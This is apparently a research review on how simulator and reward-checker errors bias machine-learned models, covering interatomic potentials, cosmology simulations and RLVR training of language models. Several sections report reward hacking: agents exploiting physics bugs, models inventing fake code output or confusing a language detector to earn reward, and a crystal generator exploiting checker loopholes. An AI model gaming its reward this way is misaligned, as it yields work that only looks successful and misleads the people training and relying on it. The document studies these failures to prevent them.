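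One of their results does have an experimental check. Experiments show that protons move faster through cesium dihydrogen phosphate than through a related compound. Direct DFT runs often miss this difference because they are too short to average over the slow rotation of the phosphate groups. Many of the untuned potentials also got it wrong, but all the tuned ones got it right. A trained model can average out the scatter from short runs by simulating for longer, but a bias in the functional would have remained.

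### Right answers from too narrow a range

A model can also go wrong when all its training answers are right. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared three widely used potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, with DFT, so DFT's own errors did not affect the comparison. The potentials had learned from the Materials Project, a public database made up largely of DFT runs that move atoms step by step into their lowest-energy arrangement. Most snapshots from these runs therefore show atoms near their resting positions, where the forces are small.

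Away from those positions, the potentials predicted forces and energies that were too low, which Deng and colleagues call softening. They underestimated the highest vibration frequency in more than 90% of 229 materials. They also mostly underestimated the energy barriers for magnesium ions moving through crystals along 470 paths, with average errors from 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0 to 0.49 eV for M3GNet. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the predicted hopping rate about 100,000 times too high.

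Deng and colleagues measured softening by plotting a potential's forces against DFT's and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 1 means no systematic error, and a lower slope means the forces are too weak. For each potential, more than 90% of 1,000 materials from outside the training data had a slope below 1. CHGNet's slope for one lithium compound was 0.859. A vibration's frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so a uniform error of that size would lower the frequencies by about 7%.

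A spring can show how correct data might produce this error. Suppose the true force is $kx$ at a stretch of $x$, and the learner fits a stiffness $\hat k$ while paying a small penalty $\lambda \hat k^2$ for steep curves, since networks often favour smooth ones. Minimising the total gives

$$\hat k = k\,\frac{\sum x_i^2}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

With a hundred examples at $x = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.16$, the fitted spring has 86% of the true stiffness. Adding one example at $x = 1.9$ raises it to 97%, which would otherwise take 361 more examples at $x = 0.1$. The numbers are chosen to resemble CHGNet's, and real networks are far more complicated, but the spring illustrates why one well-placed example can improve the fit as much as hundreds of poorly placed ones.

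Deng and colleagues corrected CHGNet's weakened forces by freezing its parameters, multiplying its energy by a single adjustable number, and fitting that number to one high-energy snapshot of the lithium compound. This multiplied every force by the same factor and raised the slope from 0.859 to 0.965. The average force error improved much less, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström, because most of the error did not come from uniformly weakened forces. Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten snapshots reduced the error to 0.125. Across the 1,000 materials, an ideal rescaling would remove about 15% of the force error. Slopes differ between materials, so each one needs its own factor.

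Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Google DeepMind's GNoME potential, trained on 89 million structures, still softened, but less. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later release of MACE-MP-0 corrects its vibrations. Hänseroth and colleagues worked with first-generation potentials and found that, without fine-tuning, they still made the bond between oxygen and hydrogen in phenol too easy to stretch and made lithium move too slowly through a lithium–silicon crystal. Softening should make lithium move too fast, so it can't be the only error.

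### Moving a network to another simulated universe

Comparing a machine-learned potential with the DFT calculations it was trained on measures how well it reproduces them. To find out how much of what a network learned is specific to its training simulator, researchers can test it on the output of a different one. Cosmologists have run this second test most thoroughly in the CAMELS project, which has run thousands of simulations of small boxes of the universe.

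Each simulation follows gravity and gas from shortly after the Big Bang to the present. Stars and black holes are too small to resolve, so each code (IllustrisTNG, SIMBA or ASTRID) has its own recipes for how they form and how they blow gas out of galaxies. The researchers vary the strength of these recipes and two properties of the universe: $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy that is matter (about 0.3), and $\sigma_8$, which measures how strongly matter clumps (about 0.8). They train a network on one code's simulations to recover both numbers from a map or a list of galaxies, and then run it on simulations from another code.

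Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and Anglés-Alcázar (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, trained a network on IllustrisTNG's maps of total matter, and it got the right cosmology from SIMBA's maps. Training on SIMBA and testing on IllustrisTNG also worked. Ni and colleagues (2023), in *The CAMELS project*, then added a third code, ASTRID. The IllustrisTNG network still got $\Omega_m$ right, but its values for $\sigma_8$ were wrong, and they were similarly wrong on a fourth code, Magneticum. ASTRID's maps look more like IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's do, so judging by appearance, one would expect the network to do better on ASTRID than on SIMBA. Ni and colleagues suspect the network relied on some complicated feature, possibly a numerical one, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happen to share.

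The choice of input also mattered. Maps of gas temperature depend heavily on the recipes for stars and black holes, and a network trained on one code's temperature maps did badly on the other's, especially for $\sigma_8$. Even codes without gas give different results. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025) describes a network trained on gravity-only simulations from Gadget. On IllustrisTNG, it got $\Omega_m$ right in some simulations and wrong in others, and $\sigma_8$ wrong in all of them. The bias was no worse than on Ramses, another gravity-only run, so differences in how programs solve the same equations can bias a network's estimates as much as missing physics does.

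The most detailed test is from September 2026. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, took a network that had learned from the positions and velocities of galaxies in 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations. Without any retraining, they ran it on 201 simulations from CROCODILE, a code with independent recipes. IllustrisTNG's black holes and stars smooth out matter on small scales by up to 27%, and CROCODILE's by only a few percent. The typical errors were:

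| Test simulations | Error in $\Omega_m$ | Error in $\sigma_8$ |
|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG, not used in training | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| CROCODILE, 155 runs within the training range of galaxy numbers | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| CROCODILE, all 201 runs | 0.132 | 0.124 |

Over all 201 runs, the network did no better than always predicting the average. Forty-six of those runs contained more galaxies than any training simulation, and they caused most of the error in $\Omega_m$. This error resembles the softening case, since the network had not been trained on such conditions. The errors in $\sigma_8$ persisted within the training range, where the codes' different recipes are the more likely cause.

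The network's uncertainty estimates were less reliable than its answers. Its errors were typically about five times the reported uncertainty, even after Nagamine and colleagues set aside the three worst runs for each quantity. Within the range of galaxy numbers, the errors were still about twice the reported uncertainty for $\Omega_m$ and nearly five times for $\sigma_8$. The output gave no indication that the input was unfamiliar. At CROCODILE's default settings, the network recovered both quantities with small biases and accurate uncertainties, so a test at those settings alone would not have revealed the problem.

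Nagamine and colleagues also changed the number of star particles that each gas particle can produce, which is a numerical setting rather than a law of nature, and left the simulated universe otherwise the same. The number of galaxies rose from 5,100 to 9,200, and the network's estimate of $\sigma_8$ rose from 0.74 to 0.89, although the true value hadn't changed.

CAMELS tests inference from outcome to cause, the kind that simulator errors damage most. It also compares simulators only with one another. The real universe may differ from all of them in the same way, so a network's success across simulators doesn't prove that it would be right about the real universe.

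### When copying does little harm

The $f$ in the algebra is the right answer to the question as written, so when a question says "neglect air resistance", the only error the model can copy from the airless simulator is numerical. The model must still learn that the phrase matters. If every training question neglects air resistance, the phrase never changes the answer, so training gives the model no incentive to attend to it. Adding a few hundred questions about real balls, with answers from a simulator that includes drag, would provide that incentive.

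A bias may also be too small to matter in RLVR, because a bias below the reward tolerance leaves the right answer inside the rewarded range. If the simulator is 2% too high and the tolerance is 5%, the checker accepts anything from about 3% below the right answer to 7% above it. A model whose answers scatter by 1% is rewarded nearly every time, whether its answers are centred on the right value or the simulator's. With a scatter of 3%, it passes 83% of the time if its answers are centred on the right value and 90% if they are centred on the simulator's, so the reward pulls it gently towards the bias. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the bias however small the bias is. RLVR is therefore the safer choice when the simulator has small known biases, provided that the model is already fairly precise.

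Some simulator errors cancel out in the quantity people use. For example, adding a constant to every energy that a potential predicts changes none of its forces. Hänseroth and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut energy errors by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but the size of those errors depends strongly on the reference calculation, so they put more weight on the smaller gain in forces. Similarly, an error shared by two simulated cases can cancel out when a physics question is about the difference between them.

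Other errors take little real data to correct because they have a simple form. Softening is roughly one factor per material, so a single snapshot can correct much of it. The error from leaving out air resistance depends on how long the object falls, so a correction that suits a one-second fall is wrong for a shorter one. Anyone hoping to fix a bias with a little real data needs to know how the bias changes with the conditions.

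### Remedies and their evidence

**Several simulators.** Suppose each simulator's bias has a part $c$ that all of them share and a part of its own, with a spread of $s$ around zero. Training on $m$ of them gives an expected squared error of

$$c^2 + \frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Extra simulators reduce only the middle term. The best evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who trained a network on temperature maps from both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. It did well on those two codes. On ASTRID, it beat the networks trained on either code alone, but its results were still clearly worse than on the two training codes, particularly for $\sigma_8$. That fits the formula, since two codes are few and they share some assumptions. Robotics engines also share many assumptions. If none of them includes air, $c$ is 18.5% for the table-tennis ball, and adding engines won't change it.

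When two engines disagree, what a language model learns depends on how their answers are combined in training. If one engine says 4.8 m and another says 5.2 m, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give each answer half the time and never the average. RLVR with a 5% tolerance works better because it favours answers between 4.94 and 5.04 m, which satisfy both checkers, over 4.8 m, which satisfies only one. A builder could also drop every question on which the engines disagree.

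Robotics researchers often vary a simulator's masses, friction and other constants during training, so that the real values fall within the range. Liu and David cite OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to handle objects in simulations with random sizes, masses and friction and then worked on the physical robot. A robot can feel that an object is slippery and adjust its grip, but a model that answers a question in one go can't adjust in this way. If the question doesn't state the friction, randomising it only teaches the model a typical answer, which is useful when the builder is unsure of the true value.

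Randomising doesn't help when the equation is wrong, because no single value of $g$ makes the airless simulator fit the real ball's whole fall.

In CAMELS, training on more varied galaxies seems to help a network generalise to other simulation codes. ASTRID's settings produce the widest range of galaxy populations, and networks trained on its galaxies generalised best. But variety can reduce accuracy when a network is tested on the same code it was trained on. When Ni and colleagues varied 28 of IllustrisTNG's parameters instead of six, the average error in $\Omega_m$ fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%, but the error in $\sigma_8$ rose from 2.4% to 6.0%. Some of that increase is justified, because varying only six parameters left out real uncertainty.

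**Mixed levels of accuracy.** A builder can run a cheap simulator many times and an expensive one occasionally, then learn the difference between them:

$$f_{\text{accurate}}(x) \approx f_{\text{cheap}}(x) + \Delta(x).$$

This works when $\Delta$ is simpler than $f$ and so needs few examples. For the falling ball, $\Delta$ is close to $-c\,t^4$ at short times, and a handful of runs with drag would determine it. Several of the potentials that Kempen and colleagues tested are trained on different kinds of DFT at once. One family, UMA, takes the type of calculation as an input, so it can keep PBE results separate from RPBE results. UMA was among the best performers, but its training set was also unusually large and varied, so we can't tell from its score how much the labelling contributed. Similar labels would suit a language model, for example "according to a simulation without air". Whatever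 the method, the errors of the most accurate simulator remain.

**Fine-tuning on measurements.** Only this remedy adds information about the bias itself. If the bias is the same everywhere, the average gap between simulator and measurement estimates it, with an uncertainty equal to the measurement scatter divided by $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ measurements. If each measurement has an uncertainty of 2.4%, like the earlier one of the table-tennis ball, 23 of them would reduce the uncertainty in the bias to 0.5%. The model could therefore learn the pattern from thousands of simulated answers and the correction from a few dozen measurements.

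The evidence that fine-tuning on laboratory data would correct these errors is mostly indirect. Deng and colleagues and Hänseroth and colleagues fine-tuned on DFT and showed that small amounts of better data can correct a pretrained model efficiently. Their results don't show that laboratory data, which are noisier and rarely give the force on each atom, would do the same. Liu, Zeng and their co-workers list experimental data as a possible source for fine-tuning, but warn that adjusting all of a network's parameters on a small data set risks overfitting. They describe a safeguard called replay, in which a shared network keeps separate outputs for the old and new tasks to preserve its earlier training. Fine-tuning on real measurements is hardly possible in cosmology, because there is only one universe to measure and nobody knows its true $\Omega_m$ independently.

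### Better simulators or real environments

The most optimistic view is that simulators will become good enough for their remaining errors not to matter. Its supporters can point to successes such as the robot hand, four-legged robots that learned in simulation to cross rough ground, and driving systems. The view also has a strong theoretical basis in physics, because the right equations for many everyday problems are known and only need to be included, as with the falling ball, where adding drag takes one line of code.

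Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, accept these successes but argue that simulation alone can't be enough. A simulator produces only situations its designers anticipated, so it misses the unforeseen ones that keep arising in real environments. Its checker also treats the simulated physics as the truth, so developers discover a mismatch with reality only through expensive real trials. Someone also has to write the simulator's reward, and a learner can seek out mistakes in it, whereas in a real environment people can observe whether something worked. Ding and Wang want AI agents to train on environments that check themselves against the world, and their main example is commercial supply platforms.

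Their mathematical argument concerns a checker that is slightly wrong. Let $V$ be the distribution of outcomes according to the checker, $V^\star$ the true distribution, and $\varepsilon$ a bound on how far $V$ diverges from $V^\star$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If no reward is larger than $C$ in size, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{V}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{V^\star}[R]\big| \le C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

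With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the reward in training can differ from the real one by up to 0.2, however long the training lasts. This is an upper limit on the damage, although Ding and Wang call it a floor. The inequality doesn't prove that there will be any damage, and a checker with a 2% bias and a 5% tolerance may do almost none. For a physics simulator, the inequality often gives no limit, because $\varepsilon$ is infinite if the simulator is certain of an outcome that can't happen in reality, such as a table-tennis ball falling 4.905 m through air in one second.

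The informal argument is better than the theorem, but how strong it is depends on the subject. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs commercial platforms of the kind they recommend. They restrict their claim to tasks that people can verify through payments, deliveries or physical results, and leave scientific verification to future work. Commerce is also hard to simulate, because no equations describe what buyers will do. They propose comparing real environments, simulation and self-generated data on equal budgets, and say that a null result would weaken their position, but nobody has run the experiment yet.

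Real data has errors too, and a model trained on measurements made with a slow clock would learn the clock's bias. Better physics also can't fix every mismatch. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, separate differences in how the world behaves from differences in what an agent sees, what it can do and what earns reward. They cite a test in which GPT-5's error rate when calling software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the requests were in Chinese instead of English. A model trained on physics only through template sentences could fail in a similar way on a question in a student's own words, even if its simulator were perfect.

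For exam-style problems with stated assumptions, better simulators and more varied wording should be enough. In chemistry and galaxy formation, the equations are approximations, and more simulation cannot reveal a bias that all the simulators share. Measurements are needed for that, but they can be far fewer than the simulated examples if they cover the conditions in which the bias changes. The case for replacing simulators with real data is weaker than Ding and Wang claim, but the case for using a modest set of measurements that no simulator helped to produce is very strong.

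## When the trained model exploits the simulator's errors

A model that only copies a simulator makes errors about as large as the simulator's usual errors. Searching for candidates that score highly in the simulator can lead to much larger errors, because the highest scores come mostly from cases where the simulator errs in the candidate's favour. This happens even without training, whenever someone uses a simulator to choose the best candidate.

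### Choosing the best score

Suppose a simulator scores 100 equally good candidate materials, and its errors are random and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The top material ranks first only because of error, and its score is on average about $2.5s$ too high. With 10,000 candidates, the excess is about $3.9s$, even though the top material is no better.

Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true values have a spread of $t$, and both the values and the errors follow normal distributions, the winner of $n$ candidates is better than the average candidate by

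$$\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\,\kappa_n, \qquad\text{and its score is too high by}\qquad \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\,\kappa_n,$$

where $\kappa_n$ is 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. If the errors are as large as the real differences, half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. If the real differences are three times larger, only a tenth is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and shows that a pass mark has a similar effect. Take a single change that makes a system worse by $e$, and a test whose errors also have a spread of $e$. The change passes as an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the test has overrated it by about $1.5e$ on average.

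Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, describe it as an optimistic bias closely related to overfitting and derive a correction. Searching can still be worthwhile despite this bias. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, researchers looked for molecules that bind to a particular protein, using a program that estimates how well each molecule fits. When they screened 2.6 billion molecules instead of 7 million, both the best scores and the measured binding improved. They tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search in the laboratory, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

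The formulas assume that the simulator is equally unreliable everywhere. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 materials belong to an unusual family for which the simulator's errors are five times larger. The top-scoring ordinary material will be overrated by about $3.9s$ and the top-scoring unusual one by about $12.5s$. If the materials are otherwise equal, the top-scoring material overall will nearly always come from the unusual 1%. A search therefore tends to select the materials for which the simulator is least reliable.

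Structural engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. Their programs divided a bracket or beam into small squares and searched for the stiffest arrangement of solid and empty squares for a given weight. The resulting designs often contained patches of alternating squares, like a chessboard. Squares that touch only at their corners make a weak structure, but Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund showed in 1995 that the simplest method of computing stiffness on such a grid greatly overrates them. Using a finer grid only made the pattern finer, but a more accurate formula for each square largely removed it.

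### Learning to find the errors

Choosing the best candidate from a fixed list can only exploit simulator errors that affect candidates already on the list. Reinforcement learning also changes what the model proposes next, so an error that raises a candidate's score in one round becomes more common in the next.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 cases of AI systems reaching surprising solutions. In one of them, OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In an early version the playing area had no edge, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. After the researchers closed off the area, the hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it. The seekers learned to stand on a box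 and "surf" it over the hiders' fort, because the program let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

The simulator can also be a neural network. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from completing a fireball, but these moves don't work in the real game.

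Language models that answer physics questions have much less freedom than these agents. They submit only an answer, so they can't push a ramp through a wall, but they can exploit the reward checker.

### Random errors in the reward

A reward checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a wrong answer's mark given to a right one. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are random, a right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Training subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between them matters:

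$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With a perfect checker, $J$ is 1. If the checker rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7, and the learning signal has 70% of its full strength. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model still learns when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets steadily worse when it is negative.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in reward checkers. The studies of random errors mostly fit this picture. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test although the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. It reached 76% with correct rewards, and learned nothing when half the rewards were flipped, where $J$ is zero. But another model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, and some models improve even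 on random rewards, for reasons researchers still dispute.

The two kinds of mistake also do unequal damage at the same $J$. In an experiment on writing code with $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with a clean checker. Part of the reason is that training also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards when it computes advantages. Suppose 5% of a large group's answers are right. A perfect checker puts the advantages of right and wrong answers 4.6 apart. If the checker rejects 20% of right answers, the gap is still 4.1. If it rewards 20% of wrong ones, the gap falls to 1.9, because four out of five rewarded answers are now wrong. Small models start with about this share of right answers on simulated physics questions, so a slightly generous checker harms their training more than a slightly strict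 one.

A simulator's errors, however, are systematic, so the same wrong answer always earns the reward. When the airless simulator supplies the answer to a question about a real table-tennis ball's one-second fall, the checker rejects every correct attempt. On that question $\rho^-$ is 1, and $J$ is negative if any attempt ignores the air. If one question in a hundred is like this, the average $J$ over the training set still looks excellent at about 0.98. But the model can recognize questions about light balls in air, so it can learn the wrong rule for those and the right rule for the rest.

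### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what such systematic errors do. They chose sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a computer knows the exact answer, and planted errors in the reward checker. They trained two models that had been through pretraining but little else, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with 256 answers per step. Then they measured how often each model got 500 new sums exactly right:

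| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards any answer within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
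| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The results fell into three groups. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up close to the level it would have reached with clean training. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls well short of that level. In a collapse, it gets worse, sometimes until it is hardly ever right. Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo3 still trailed by more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector.

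Systematic false positives did the lasting damage, and how much depended on the habits that came with the rewarded word. A model that begins with "Certainly" can go on to do the sum properly. For "python", the models learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$,

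$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would have given answer $y$. A negative value means that answers with the pattern tend to be worse than average.

They then repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model hardly picked it up and reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage, and accuracy stalled at 68%. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which behaviour the errors reward as well as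 the starting error rate.

### What the results mean for a 5% tolerance

The rule that rewarded nearby answers is the most similar to a simulator's reward tolerance. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer fell inside the 10% margin. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Widening the margin tenfold made little difference. This happened because approximate sums are easy. Rounding each number in the example to a whole number gives 79, which is 0.8% away from the true 79.637 and would pass a 1% or 5% tolerance.

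Egashira and colleagues also got a result that looks worse for simulator training when they tried Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. When they rewarded nearly correct answers, training collapsed at every tolerance they tried except 0.01%, where it stalled. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct sums, so the reward didn't encourage it to improve. Prabhudesai and colleagues used larger models from the same Qwen2.5 Instruct family and a 5% tolerance.

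Their training didn't collapse, perhaps because the models could still get much more reward. Even after training, none of them got more than 22% of the simulated numeric questions right. A model needs most of the physics to get roughly the right answer for a chain of pulleys, but it can approximate a sum just by rounding. An answer 1% away from the simulator's value may also be good enough for a physics question, whereas in arithmetic it is wrong.

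The arithmetic results therefore count against a 5% tolerance only on questions that a crude method can answer to within 5%, such as a wedge problem where the glued version gives nearly the same acceleration. Even if there are few such questions at the start, a model may still settle on the crude method, because a stalled reward doesn't push it to improve.

Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided errors by halving the margin and putting all of it on one side of the true answer. The checker made fewer mistakes because it rewarded a smaller range of answers, but both models, especially OLMo3, ended up worse than with the symmetric margin. Training could also collapse, where before it had only stalled. The researchers attribute this to a steady push towards answers that are too high or too low.

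A biased simulator creates this situation. Suppose its values are 5% too high and the tolerance is 5%. The checker then accepts answers from just below the true value to about 10% above it. A model whose answers scatter by 3% earns the reward 53% of the time if it aims at the truth, and 92% of the time if it aims 5% too high. With the 2% bias in the earlier example, the figures were 83% and 90%. The incentive to reproduce the error therefore grows quickly as the bias approaches the tolerance, and a builder who knows the direction of a bias should correct the recorded answers for it instead of widening the tolerance.

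Even occasional access to a better checker helps. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten and the faulty one on the rest, most plateaus became delays. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. Either way, the models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For a simulator, this suggests mixing in a small share of questions with answers from measurements or a much more accurate simulation code. The idea needs testing, because no measurement is a perfect checker and all of this evidence comes from one kind of sum. The main results held for three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3.

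### Errors that training leaves alone

Not every systematic error grows. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that nobody had planted, in programming exercises whose weak tests let the same wrong programs through every time. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, one with the original tests (about three per exercise) and the other with about 105 tests per exercise. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but the two versions finished only 0.2 points apart on new exercises.

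About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. But their share was the same at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. They were genuine attempts that happened to be rewarded. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training, and 400 steps may well be too few for a model to discover a trick.

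Before training, Zhang also ran a check that took little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each exercise, and Zhang counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The counts predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The builder of a physics generator could run a similar check by collecting the untrained model's wrong answers to a sample of questions and counting how many fall within the tolerance.

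Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the whole literature, that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors cause plateaus and collapses if the model can learn to trigger them, and otherwise reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Wrong answer keys are an example of systematic errors that a model can't trigger. When researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. A simulator that leaves out air produces similar answer keys, since ignoring air is a mistake that models already make.

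The 58 studies cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Each defence against errors that a model can trigger has been tried on only one task or a few models.

### A crystal generator that learned to please its checker

The clearest scientific case is a program that generates new crystals. A crystal is a small block of atoms repeated in every direction, and the generator chooses the elements, their positions and the shape of the block. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make such a generator propose more materials that are stable and new. The model being trained chooses what the simulator will compute.

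The reward depends on an energy estimate from UMA, a machine-learned potential that approximates quantum-mechanical (DFT) calculations. UMA moves the atoms of each proposed crystal to a resting arrangement, then estimates the crystal's energy. The reward checker compares that energy with the convex hull, the lowest energy that the same atoms could reach as any mixture of known materials. A crystal on the hull cannot lower its energy by breaking up into known materials. One up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull counts as metastable, meaning it may survive in practice.

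Before reinforcement learning, 13.4% of 2,500 generated crystals were metastable, different from one another and absent from a database of about five million. Afterwards, 45.5% met all three conditions. When Prakash and colleagues instead selected the 2,500 best-scoring crystals from nearly 48,000 made by the untrained generator, only 7.7% did, because most of the top scorers were already known materials.

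Reaching 45.5% took several attempts, because each early reward had a loophole:

| What the reward paid for | What the generator learned to produce | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that barely move when UMA relaxes the crystal | Crystals that sit still but have implausible energies | Based the reward on energy |
| Strong bonding | Fluorides, although more stable alternatives exist | Measured energy against the hull |
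| Any distance below the hull | Lithium–oxygen crystals that UMA wrongly puts far below it | Gave no extra reward below the hull |
| Being on or near the hull | Crystals of elements with few known materials to compare against | Gave no credit where there are fewer than 12 such materials |
| The same, with no credit in those cases | Pure elements packed in unusual ways | Gave pure elements a penalty |

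The lithium–oxygen crystals are a strict case of the trained model exploiting a simulator error. UMA's energy predictions for them were wrong, and the hull was nearly empty in that region, so an uncapped reward grew with the size of the error. With a cap, a crystal on the hull earned the same reward as one that seemed to lie far below it. The final version penalizes any crystal that appears more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, because such a value almost certainly means that UMA's prediction is wrong.

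The second-to-last change was a sensible precaution that opened another loophole. It withheld credit from a crystal by setting its advantage to zero and leaving it out of the group's average. But a crystal that scores below average gets a negative advantage, so the model could avoid that penalty by generating crystals that received no credit. The share of crystals in these poorly charted regions rose from 19% to 58% during training, and nearly all of the increase came from pure elements. For instance, magnesium atoms stacked in a pattern that the database doesn't list have an energy close to that of ordinary magnesium and match no known structure. They therefore passed every test for a new material, although nobody would call them a discovery.

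In that run, 37.6% of the crystals passed the benchmark, which looked like a near tripling. But pure elements made up 53.5% of these successes. Without them, 437 compounds passed, compared with 329 before training. The problem was the benchmark's definition of success, and other published versions have the same flaw. UMA was not badly wrong about these crystals.

The final reward for a crystal is

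$$r = -1 + c\,(r_{\text{stab}} + r_{\text{new}} + 1) + 0.4\,r_{\text{div}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{stab}}$ is 0 on or just below the hull and falls to −1 at 1 eV per atom above it, and a pure element always gets −1. The term $r_{\text{new}}$ is 1 for a crystal that is new and unlike the others in its batch. The factor $c$ falls from 1 to 0 as the same composition turns up more than three times in a group, and $r_{\text{div}}$, between 0 and 1, rewards variety across the batch. A new crystal on the hull gets a reward of at least 1, while an equally new packing of a pure element gets one point less. Pure elements fell to 4 of the 1,138 successes. Prakash and colleagues put these safeguards in the reward because a standard one, a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, had not stopped an earlier drift towards fluorine compounds.

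### How far the quantum-mechanical check goes

UMA supplied the reward and was also one of the benchmark's three potentials, so a gain could partly reflect UMA's errors. The researchers therefore recomputed a sample of crystals with DFT, which no reward had used. Sixty-seven of these crystals had enough known materials for comparison. DFT agreed for 63 of them on whether the crystal was within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and the energies differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average.

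Those 67 crystals came from several versions of the generator, including 28 from a run that still had the pure-element loophole. DFT agreed on 20 of the 22 crystals from the final version, which is good but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. DFT also agreed on 19 of 21 crystals in poorly explored regions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the DFT hull lacks the same competing materials, and accurate energies can't reveal materials nobody has found yet. Crystals from these regions make up 23.5% of the final successes. Without them, the yield still rose about threefold, from about 10.5% to 34.8%.

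The benchmark rated 8 crystals fully stable before training and 7 after, so the whole gain came from metastable crystals, those just above the hull. A harsher version of the reward, which penalised every crystal in a poorly charted region, reached only 33.6% overall but produced nearly as many successes in well-charted regions, about 810 compared with 870. A builder who wants trustworthy results rather than a high benchmark score could use the harsher version and lose few of those successes.

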